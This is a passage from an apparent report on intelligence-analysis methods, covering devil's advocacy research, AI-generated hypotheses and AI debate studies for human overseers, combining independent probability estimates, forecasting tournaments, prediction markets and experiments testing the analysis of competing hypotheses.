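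The benefit of a dissenter who is also wrong is less certain than that of one who is right. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and the experimenters could not assign people to groups entirely at random. A 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit. In it, 12 per cent of groups with conflicting preferences solved a similar problem, against 24 per cent of those without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled the disagreement more directly, which makes their result more persuasive, but it is still one experiment with students. The students knew that a correct answer existed and that their partners held different facts, whereas analysts often know neither.

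The experiment also had no devil's advocates, so it shows that real disagreement is valuable but not that assigned disagreement is any worse. The last row of its results is at least as important for an overseer, because groups in which everyone had all the facts did better than groups with any kind of disagreement. If one analyst has the satellite pictures, another has an informant's report and a third knows about a road contract, they should probably start by sharing what they have.

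### Why a devil's advocate can still be useful

Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, and they favoured devil's advocacy over no challenge. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk also interpret past research as showing that groups do better with devil's advocacy, or with dialectical inquiry, in which the challenger offers a counter-proposal as well as criticism.

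These results and Nemeth's can both be right because the comparisons differ. Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with the "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* defines as basing decisions on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. A devil's advocate can be better than no dissenter but worse than a sincere one. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found this in groups of two to seven people, where devil's advocacy reduced confirmation bias, but by less than genuine disagreement did.

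Nemeth's design also removed one of the advocate's possible advantages, the chance to find new evidence. The advocate and the sincere dissenter had to use the same script so that the study could isolate the effect of sincerity. Outside the laboratory, an advocate with an afternoon to search might find a road contract that nobody else had looked for. And if everyone else agrees about the trucks, then without an advocate there may be no counter-argument at all.

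*Uncovering hidden profiles* gives some support to this more favourable view. In its experiment, when members held different information, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the best answer is harder to piece together. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that artificial dissent may improve decisions partly by giving the discussion a structure. If so, a written procedure might provide some of the same benefit without anyone having to pretend to disagree.

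Schwenk's baseline is the closest of these comparisons to the position of an overseer who receives a finished draft from an AI system, because the overseer has a proposal and nobody to oppose it. The experiments used proposals from human experts, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to AI drafts. Much of the other research also concerns groups, whose members can argue with each other in a way that an overseer reading alone cannot.

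### Choosing the challengers

The research favours looking for people who already disagree before telling anyone to disagree. This means asking several people with access to the evidence for their private views before they discuss it, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did. In one trial, 83 students with slightly different files split 25, 33, 31 and 11 per cent among four candidates. The researchers had made three candidates equally attractive, so a real question may produce less variety. Still, it takes only a few minutes to ask three colleagues what they think the trucks are for, and if one says road-building, the officer has found someone who already disagrees.

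The officer should then ask that colleague to argue the case as their own, and avoid calling it a devil's advocate exercise. In Nemeth's second experiment, assigning the role removed the benefit of dissent even when the advocate sincerely held the view. The Catholic Church, which invented the devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints, abolished the traditional post in 1983. According to Nemeth, it later invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism improved the scrutiny anyway, though there is no way to know.

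When nobody disagrees, or the only dissenter won't speak up, assigning someone to dissent is better than accepting the silence, especially if that person has time to build a serious case. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing a memo on why a stock they have decided to buy is the wrong choice, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this close to authentic dissent because the writers have to take seriously the possibility that they are wrong. This is an expert's opinion about one firm, not an experimental result, and a commander with an hour to decide can't wait several days for a memo.

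The challenger should also have the original reports and should finish with an estimate. One official asked Colby's staff what anyone could do with an advocate's position except ask policymakers to worry about it. Mudd later made much the same complaint about the Red Cell. An estimate such as "There is a 40 per cent chance that this is a road project, and a contract with a construction firm would raise it to 80" gives the overseer a probability to weigh and evidence to look for.

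Agencies can't do this for every paper. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, proposed appointing an advocate only when a paper was unusually important, its judgments were clearly controversial or a mistake would do serious harm. The advocate would be a senior officer who worked on the paper from beginning to end. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. Colby's staff had already noted in their 1974 study of the options that the forms of challenge managers were most willing to accept were generally those least likely to have any real effect.

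## The case for AI-generated alternatives

Assigned dissent takes up staff time, which is presumably why General Wilson wanted to reserve it for the papers that mattered most. AI could greatly reduce that time. A system that writes an assessment of the forty trucks in a minute can write the cases for a road project and for a bluff in another minute each. It also has no career to put at risk by disagreeing with a general.

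An essay on tradecraft reform in The Cipher Brief applies this argument to ACH, which has always been slow and laborious. AI tools can now test hypotheses "at scale", and the essayist thinks this makes the technique "both more important and more achievable". The volume of data strengthens the argument, since by 2023 the NGA was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, and rating each one against just three hypotheses would require 210,000 ratings a second.

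Speed could also help decision-makers directly. Another essay in The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical commander or ambassador who has 30 minutes before meeting a foreign counterpart and uses them to test an assumption against alternative scenarios. A human staff could rarely produce those scenarios in time.

Practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team argue in The Cipher Brief that agencies should also keep the alternatives they reject. Analysts would record each judgment as structured data when they make it, along with the reliability of the sources and the weight they gave them. Nobody could revise the record later, so the agency could score it against what happened. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better,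 so a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of attack scores 0.04 if the attack comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scoring rejected hypotheses this way might show an agency that it regularly rejects hypotheses that turn out to be correct.

The practitioners concede that keeping such a record doesn't in itself make anyone more accurate, and that they don't yet have a long track record. They also leave judgment to human analysts, because a model's account of its own reasoning doesn't reliably show why it reached a conclusion. Pfaff goes further and maintains that AI cannot think, noting that a language model, if asked, will output a statement that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. That statement is weak evidence if models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. A more useful test is whether the models' alternatives help people reach correct answers, which may depend on who thinks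 of the hypotheses and who argues for them.

### Prompting one model through ACH

In the simplest design, one model does nearly everything. The officer gives it the question and the reports, then asks for one piece of work at a time: an unranked list of hypotheses, a list of evidence that includes what is missing, a rating for every cell of the matrix, and only then a ranking. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Splitting up the job should make it harder for the model to produce a conclusion first and fill in the matrix to match, though this could still happen.

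The officer still chooses the reports and checks the matrix, but does the checking after the model has proposed an answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger (2026) concluded from ten datasets that people cannot distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice well enough.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models propose hypotheses, using a benchmark called HypoArena. Its 988 cases, from six fields, came from documents whose writers already knew the conclusion, such as accident reports and research papers. AI agents removed the conclusions and kept the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses worth investigating, with evidence for each or a plan to test it. Each model did this once directly and once with a library from which it could choose a sequence of structured techniques. The library had 12 techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and chronologies.

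An AI judge compared pairs of answers on qualities such as breadth, grounding in the facts and usefulness to an investigator, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings. Human experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the models in almost the same order, although agreement was much weaker in biomedicine.

Nine models' ratings rose with the techniques and six fell. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without the techniques, gained 88 points with them, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58. Without the techniques, the strongest and weakest models were about 340 points apart.

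The effect of the techniques seems to have depended on the type of case. With them, 11 of the 15 models did better on cases from finance, IT failures and safety investigations, but 12 of the 15 did worse on cases from biomedicine, machine learning and social science. Models were asked for a single hypothesis in the scientific cases and for as many as the facts supported in the others, so techniques for comparing explanations may help mainly when a model can submit several. That is mildly encouraging for intelligence work, which usually needs more than one explanation.

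Zhong and colleagues also noticed a failure they call candidate compression. Some models, particularly when using the techniques, developed a good range of explanations in their working notes but submitted only a few. An officer who reads only the final answer might never learn that the model had considered a bluff, so officers should ask for the full list.

When an AI judge compared answers in pairs, the hypotheses from three models working without the techniques ranked above those the researchers had extracted from the experts' documents. But the experts' hypotheses came first when the same judge scored each answer separately, so the result depends heavily on the scoring method.

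HypoArena measured the quality of the text, so a high rating doesn't establish that the model's list contained the true cause. Nobody used the lists to make a decision either, so *Before the Action* offers no evidence about an overseer's accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) is slightly more relevant because it measured whether models' forecasts were correct. Its prompts included scenario analysis and the premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that a forecast has failed and explains why. After correcting for the number of prompts compared, none of them made the forecasts significantly more or less accurate. This result concerns the model's own accuracy, and a list of scenarios could still help the person reading it.

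### Two models argue and a person decides

In an AI debate, the officer first writes down an answer and a level of confidence. One model then argues that the trucks mean an attack, and another argues that they are there to build a road. The debate usually has three rounds, so each model can respond to what the other wrote. In some versions the officer can question them. The officer then gives a final answer. Supporters of debate hope that a false case will be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its faults.

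Two recent studies compared debate with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that was wrong about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The AI systems had access to reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. It had 507 participants across all its experiments, and each judged only one exchange.

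Both studies measured the accuracy of the human judges, before and after:

| Study | What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser resembles an overseer reading one AI draft more closely than debate does, and its results are more worrying. When the adviser in the COVID-19 study argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge ended up with the right answer in only 49 per cent of sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of all sessions with an adviser, compared with 9 per cent of debates. Hearing a rival case therefore seems to protect people who are already right,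 as well as helping some who are wrong. For the sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser was smaller and not statistically significant.

Part of the larger gain in the other study may be recovery from an unlucky start, because its judges began at 41 per cent when guessing would have got them to 50. The best results came when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers into a vote weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63 per cent before people talked and 62 per cent afterwards. Pooling facts was essential in the pilot-selection experiment, but the judges of a debate have all read the same arguments and have little to pool. Three officers who have read the same AI debate may therefore do better to vote separately than to talk it over.

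Replacing the officer with an AI judge would save more time, but the effects on accuracy are unpredictable. In the same study, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

Both human studies used questions with two possible answers, one of which was true, so one debater always had the truth on its side. An officer who stages a debate between two explanations, an attack and a road project, has no such guarantee, because both would be wrong if the trucks were a bluff. The debaters were also copies of one model, so they may share errors that neither would expose. Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues gave mixed results. Debate did best when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not, and without that advantage it did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

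### An AI devil's advocate in a group

AI can also raise objections while a group discusses a decision. The software follows the conversation and posts a counter-argument when members seem to be agreeing too quickly. The people provide the facts, do most of the discussing and make the decision.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 138 groups of three strangers who had to choose the best of three job candidates. As in the pilot-selection experiment, members held different facts and had to pool them. After each new message, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how much it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate. If the highest-scoring intervention was above 70, the system sent it, either to the whole group or privately to one member. The system had no access to the candidates' ratings or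 to which candidate was the right choice.

With the AI, 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent) chose correctly, whether the messages were public or private, compared with 15 of 46 (33 per cent) without it. This is a large improvement in a direct measure of human accuracy. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries and prompts. In addition, a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member rather than from finding a better answer.

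A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), found no such gain. It gave 281 groups a similar problem, choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator running on the older GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. The newer result may reflect a better model, better-timed messages or an easier task. Until someone replicates it, the newer result is a better reason for an agency to run a trial than to adopt a policy.

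AI-generated counter-arguments might make dissent easier for junior staff, who risk nothing when the objection comes from software. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the seniors a say in the junior's pay. GPT-4o posted a counter-argument after roughly every eight messages. Members were more satisfied with the process and the decision than in discussions without it, but they did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and a group can be satisfied with a wrong decision. An overseer could easily mistake the satisfaction of having heard the other side for a proper check.

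None of these experiments compared an AI advocate with a sincere human dissenter. Nemeth's results give some reason to doubt that the AI would work as well, because everyone knows the software is objecting on instruction. But it can object at every meeting, including those where no colleague would.

### The person writes the hypotheses and the AI searches

In a third design, the overseer writes the rival judgments and the AI looks for evidence for and against each, which reverses the division of labour in the first design. MITRE's *Intelligence After Next Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* proposed similar search tools to help analysts find information both for and against their initial hypotheses. The US intelligence agencies' research agency also explored the idea through REASON, a programme it launched in 2023. According to gwaipa's *LLMs to Fill the Void*, REASON points analysts to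 evidence they have not considered and to gaps in their reasoning.

The most detailed recent example is GroundWork, which Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, demonstrated with a question about rare-earth magnets. It works as follows:

1. The analyst uploads a set of documents, and the software extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, each with a link to its source. In the demonstration these were five public assessments of the magnet supply chain.
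2. The analyst writes the competing judgments. Here there were two: that the United States can close its supply gap within five years, and that it cannot.
3. The AI retrieves relevant passages and marks each as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each judgment.
4. The software arranges the results in a matrix like the one in ACH, with the most diagnostic evidence at the top.
5. The analyst opens the sources, overrides ratings, and sets evidence aside to see whether a judgment survives without it. The AI can propose additions, but they enter the working argument only if the analyst accepts them.

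In the demonstration, the evidence barely distinguished the two judgments because most of it described conditions that both sides accept, such as dependence on China. A summary might have listed many signs of vulnerability and left the reader fairly sure that the gap would persist. The matrix led instead to a list of things to watch, mainly whether new processing and magnet factories could expand fast enough.

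The overseer supplies the hypotheses, the final ratings, and a judgment of how much each source is worth, which is more than in the other designs. A medical demonstration shows why judging the sources matters. A researcher asked whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the software found sixteen items in favour and four against. Twelve of the sixteen came from studies in mice, and a trial in patients had found no additional benefit. Going by the count would have led to the wrong conclusion, which the researcher avoided by sorting the evidence by source.

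Vink and colleagues also showed GroundWork to four professionals: a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist. Each session was a guided walkthrough of about an hour, using demonstrations the researchers had written. The attorney explained that a ruling from a higher court can outweigh any number from lower ones, which a tally of support doesn't capture. The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking". All four recognised their own kind of reasoning in the software, but none worked in intelligence, and the researchers didn't measure whether it made anyone's conclusions more accurate.

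The data analyst objected that working through the documents helped people learn to understand them, and that handing the process over meant losing some control. This objection applies to every design here. An overseer who receives a complete matrix may save an afternoon but know less about the trucks than someone who spent that time reading the documents.

This design also depends on the overseer to think of the possible explanations. If the officer lists only "attack" and "road project", the AI will search for evidence about those two and may return nothing that suggests a bluff. GroundWork partly makes up for this by letting the analyst ask the AI for further claims to test.

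## The case for independent estimates

The psychologists David Mandel, Philip Tetlock and Mandeep Dhami, with several colleagues, want agencies to collect separate probability judgments from several people, combine them arithmetically and score them against what happens. This approach would mostly let analysts reason in their own way, whereas ACH, assigned dissent and AI challengers all try to change how people think about the trucks.

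One criticism of prescribed methods is that they neglect noise, the random scatter among people judging the same evidence. Noise differs from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, and a procedure with many steps may add to it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that instructions for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) don't clearly define the "consistency" that analysts have to rate. One analyst may take it to mean how probable a report is if an attack is coming, and another how probable an attack is given the report. In a matrix with 140 cells, they could differ on any of the 140 ratings.

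Mandel and Tetlock also object that warnings about bias usually address error in only one direction. An analyst who keeps hearing about overconfidence will probably state lower confidence, which makes the analyst's estimates worse if they were already too cautious. Mandel had found such caution in Canadian strategic forecasts.

Averaging and statistical correction come after the analysis, so they work however people reached their judgments. In the 2018 trial, these methods cut analysts' average error by 61 per cent, while Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not improve accuracy.

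Scoring is just as important to the argument. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recommended that agencies regularly measure their forecasting accuracy. Mellers argues in a National Academies publication that without these measurements, agencies cannot judge whether new analytic tools are useful. Her argument also applies to AI drafting assistants.

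### What independence is worth

Suppose several officers estimate the chance of an attack, and all are equally good at it. The variance of an estimate measures how widely its errors scatter. Let n be the number of estimates and r the correlation between any two officers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

Variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (r + (1 − r)/n)

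*Hear Both Sides* (2026) derives an equivalent formula by adding up every pairing of estimates. Five officers make 25 pairings, counting each officer paired with themselves and each pair in both directions. The 5 self-pairings each contribute the full variance of a single estimate, and the other 20 each contribute r times that variance. If r is 0, the total is 5 times the variance, and dividing by 25 leaves 20 per cent of it. If r is 0.6, the total is 5 + 20 × 0.6 = 17 times the variance, which leaves 68 per cent.

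Dividing 1 by the fraction that remains gives the number of fully independent estimates that would do equally well.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Variance left with five estimates | Equivalent independent estimates | Most that any number of estimates could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/r, a ceiling that *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) also gives. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand officers are worth less than two whose errors are unrelated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

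This is the main reason to withhold the AI system's answer from people at first. Those who read its figure of 80 per cent before making their own estimates are likely to share some of its error, which raises r, and their agreement may then look like confirmation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. Asking more AI systems may not help much, because different models' errors are correlated.

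The formula leaves out constant bias. If all five officers overestimate the chance of an attack by 20 percentage points, their average will also be 20 points too high, and only a record of past forecasts is likely to reveal the error.

It also assumes that the estimates are equally good. Suppose the AI system's errors have a variance of 1 and the officer's a variance of 4, and the two are independent. A simple average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so the officer would do better to copy the AI system. But giving the AI system's estimate 80 per cent of the weight and the officer's 20 per cent reduces the variance to 0.8, which is lower than that of either estimate alone. Even a fairly poor second estimate can be useful, provided it is independent and somebody has tracked past accuracy well enough to know how much weight to give it.

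### Writing the estimate first

A procedure based on these ideas could work as follows:

1. Someone turns the issue into a question with a definite answer, such as "Will the neighbouring army cross the border before 1 June?"
2. Each person with access to the evidence writes down a probability and their main reasons, before seeing the AI system's answer or a colleague's.
3. The overseer compares the estimates with each other and with the AI system's.
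4. If any two differ by more than an agreed margin, say 20 percentage points, the people involved look for the report or assumption behind the gap and check it.
5. Everyone writes a second estimate. The file keeps both versions so that the agency can score them later.

Suppose the officer estimates 30 per cent, one colleague 35, another 75, and the AI system 80. The second colleague and the AI system's draft both mention a report that the army has cancelled leave, which the officer and the first colleague haven't read. Because the estimates differed, the officer now knows to read that report, and everyone's second estimate will depend largely on how good its source is. The officer may well end up closer to the AI system's estimate, but will have a reason for the change.

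The 20-point margin is arbitrary. An office that finds itself investigating every question, or none, should change it.

The estimates need to be numbers because words hide disagreement. In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent asked the colleagues responsible what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends explicit percentages for such estimates. It also prefers simply combining forecasts on a platform to running a prediction market, in which people trade on outcomes.

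Three people may be a sensible minimum for independent estimates. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters judged the reasoning in 64 analytic reports against criteria based on ODNI's standards. Individual ratings were unreliable, but combined ratings had good to excellent reliability, and the paper recommends at least three raters. The study measured how well raters agreed about quality, not how accurate forecasts were.

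An overseer with no colleagues available can make two estimates and average them. This helps less than averaging different people's estimates, but the research reviewed in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that it helps more when the second estimate starts from a different premise. The officer could make one estimate from the pictures and another from how often such build-ups have led to attacks.

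### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence for combining forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research agency, sponsored from 2010 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

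Mellers and Tetlock led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project did better than the simple average of the crowd. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested three reasons for this and found support for all of them: training, teams and tracking. Training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. Teams let them share information and discuss their reasons. Through tracking, the project picked out the top 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", put them to work together and gave their predictions more weight in its algorithm.

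Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) later found in *Bias, Information, Noise* that noise reduction contributed most to the improvement from all three methods, even training designed to correct biases. This supports Mandel and Tetlock's complaint that agencies worry too much about bias and too little about noise.

The success of teams seems to count against keeping estimates independent, since people who talk to each other will probably make more similar errors. But talking also lets them exchange facts, and in the pilot-selection experiment, groups that had all the facts always chose correctly. If people write down their estimates both before and after the discussion, they should keep much of the benefit of independence and of shared facts.

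*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* corrects a popular exaggeration of the tournament's results, that superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts. That figure comes from comparing the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market used by the analysts, so part of the gap came from the method rather than the people.

### A prediction market on a classified network

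In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60 per cent. The classified market opened in 2010 and used points instead of money. By the time its funding ended in 2020, it had received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

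*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared a prediction market with 41 highly regarded intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the reports' were 42 points away. The market could draw on newer information, but its advantage was smaller when more time had passed since the report, which suggests that newer information was not the main reason for the advantage.

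Before opening each report, the readers had also written down their own probabilities, and they updated them afterwards. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, used these figures to challenge the result. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own estimates before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the reports | 0.252 |
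| Readers' own estimates after reading | 0.150 |

Readers working alone were about as accurate as the market. Their interpretations of the reports tended to follow their own opinions (a correlation of 0.52), so the poor score in the third row may reflect the difficulty of extracting a number from prose more than the quality of the reports. Mandel has long recommended combining forecasts, but he concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out an advantage for the market.

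The last row is interesting for an overseer because these readers committed to an estimate, read somebody else's assessment and then revised. However, their revisions made the estimate more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, which is not a significant difference. Also, nobody read the reports without estimating first, so the study can't show that estimating first helped.

The tournament is good evidence that agencies can improve on a simple average of forecasts. The evidence that crowds beat the agencies' own written analysis is much weaker.

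### RAND's proposals

Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to trust structured techniques less. RAND's Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) would keep the techniques and add forecasting. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, they present forecasting as a supporting discipline that can work alongside red teams and scenario planning. Their approach should be easier for agencies to accept, but it also lets them keep techniques that may not work.

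*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes one way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners write scenarios, identify the forces behind each one and the signals that would accompany it, and turn the most informative signals into questions forecasters can answer. The planners then use the forecasters' probabilities and reasons to update the scenarios. For the border town, planners might ask whether fuel will reach the forward depots by Friday to test the "attack" scenario, and whether surveyors will arrive to test the "road project" one. If an answer is unexpected, they re-examine their assumptions. RAND and Metaculus call the approach exploratory.

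### Objections to averaging and scoring

Averaging estimates can hide the best-informed one. Satopää and colleagues use a coin game to explain the difference between bias, information and noise in a forecaster's predictions. A researcher tosses a coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Forecasters who have seen neither toss should say 25 per cent, but one who saw the first toss land tails should say 0. If four forecasters have seen nothing and a fifth saw the tails, their average is 20 per cent, although the right answer is 0. However, someone who mistakenly relied on an unrelated toss that landed tails would also say 0, so the overseer can't tell from the number alone whether the outlier is better informed or wrong. The forecasters' written reasons might show which it is, so the overseer should investigate large gaps before averaging.

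Averages can mislead even when everyone reasons perfectly. If two forecasters are estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads, and each sees a different toss land heads, each should say 50 per cent. Their average is also 50 per cent, although anyone who had seen both tosses would be certain. The forecasters can solve this by sharing what they saw. Statisticians can also move forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which has reduced underconfidence in strategic forecasts, but they need a track record to know how far to adjust.

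A second complaint is that many intelligence questions can't be scored because they never get a clear answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reply that this concern is generally unfounded. Stastny and Lehner had to drop only two of their 105 questions because nobody could settle them. But they had chosen passages that looked likely to produce answerable questions, and a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions may not produce one. Warnings are also hard to score. If the officer's warning leads to reinforcements and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong or the reinforcements may have worked. Agencies can score smaller questions about fuel or surveyors instead, but they may end up measuring what is easy to settle rather than what matters. Comparing estimates before a decision is useful even if nobody learns the answer.

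Critics also say that a probability doesn't explain anything. A commander who hears "40 per cent" doesn't know what would change that estimate or what the other side wants. Supporters mostly accept this and keep the written analysis. RAND (2025) says its forecasting service provides detailed rationales along with the probabilities. Stastny and Lehner found some evidence that explanations are valuable apart from their conclusions. In 37 cases a reader moved their estimate away from the report's forecast, and in 32 of those the new estimate was more accurate.

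Bureaucratic politics and a lack of interest in probabilities, rather than a lack of explanation, seem to have kept the classified market largely out of intelligence reports. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent said that analysts and decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and only 8 per cent mentioned a lack of transparency. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market in its ten years.

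## Tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses

US agencies made little use of their prediction market but kept teaching ACH, which very few people had tested. In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and David Mandel found only six experiments on it. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, although parts of it may help, and they advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel had helped run several of the experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own work, but researchers who had no part in his experiments have mostly reached similar results.

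### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative test is the 2018 trial of 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, held during a training course. The analysts were 28 years old on average and had spent about 14 months in the job. The researchers randomly split them into two groups of 25. One group had the organisation's usual half-day of ACH training and then applied all eight steps of the method to the exercise. The other group had its training after the exercise.

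The exercise asked analysts to judge which of four tribes a man belonged to, after he was captured at random in an imaginary region. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each trait was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, which counted against his being Acanda, because only 10 per cent of that tribe were. A truth serum ruled out lying. The analysts gave a probability for each tribe, and the researchers compared their answers with those from Bayes' rule, treating the 12 facts as independent.

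| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column shows how much the 12 facts raised or lowered each tribe's chances, and the effect was nearly the same for the Acanda and the Conda. The Conda are nearly six times as likely as the Acanda mainly because there are six times as many of them. An analyst therefore had to use the population shares, or base rates, to get the right answer, but ACH has no step for them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the trial and found that only 3 of the 25 ACH users had taken base rates into account, compared with 13 of the 25 analysts who did not use ACH.

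The main results were:

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

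An average error of 0.26 means a typical probability was 26 percentage points from the correct one. The ACH users did worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11.

Neither group did well. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25 per cent would have been off by 17, 10, 21 and 6 points, an average of 13.5, which is better than the average analyst in either group. Much of the error arose because the analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 100 per cent, which often happens when people judge several possibilities one at a time.

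The ACH users were much better at judging how useful each fact was. The researchers asked everyone to rate the usefulness of each fact, then compared the ratings with how much the fact improved the chance of naming the right tribe. The correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. Rating every item against every hypothesis therefore seems to show people which evidence is diagnostic, as Heuer hoped. Yet the ACH users who judged usefulness best were hardly more accurate than the rest of their group, while in the other group the better judges of usefulness did give more accurate probabilities. The researchers had not predicted this difference and wanted the finding replicated.

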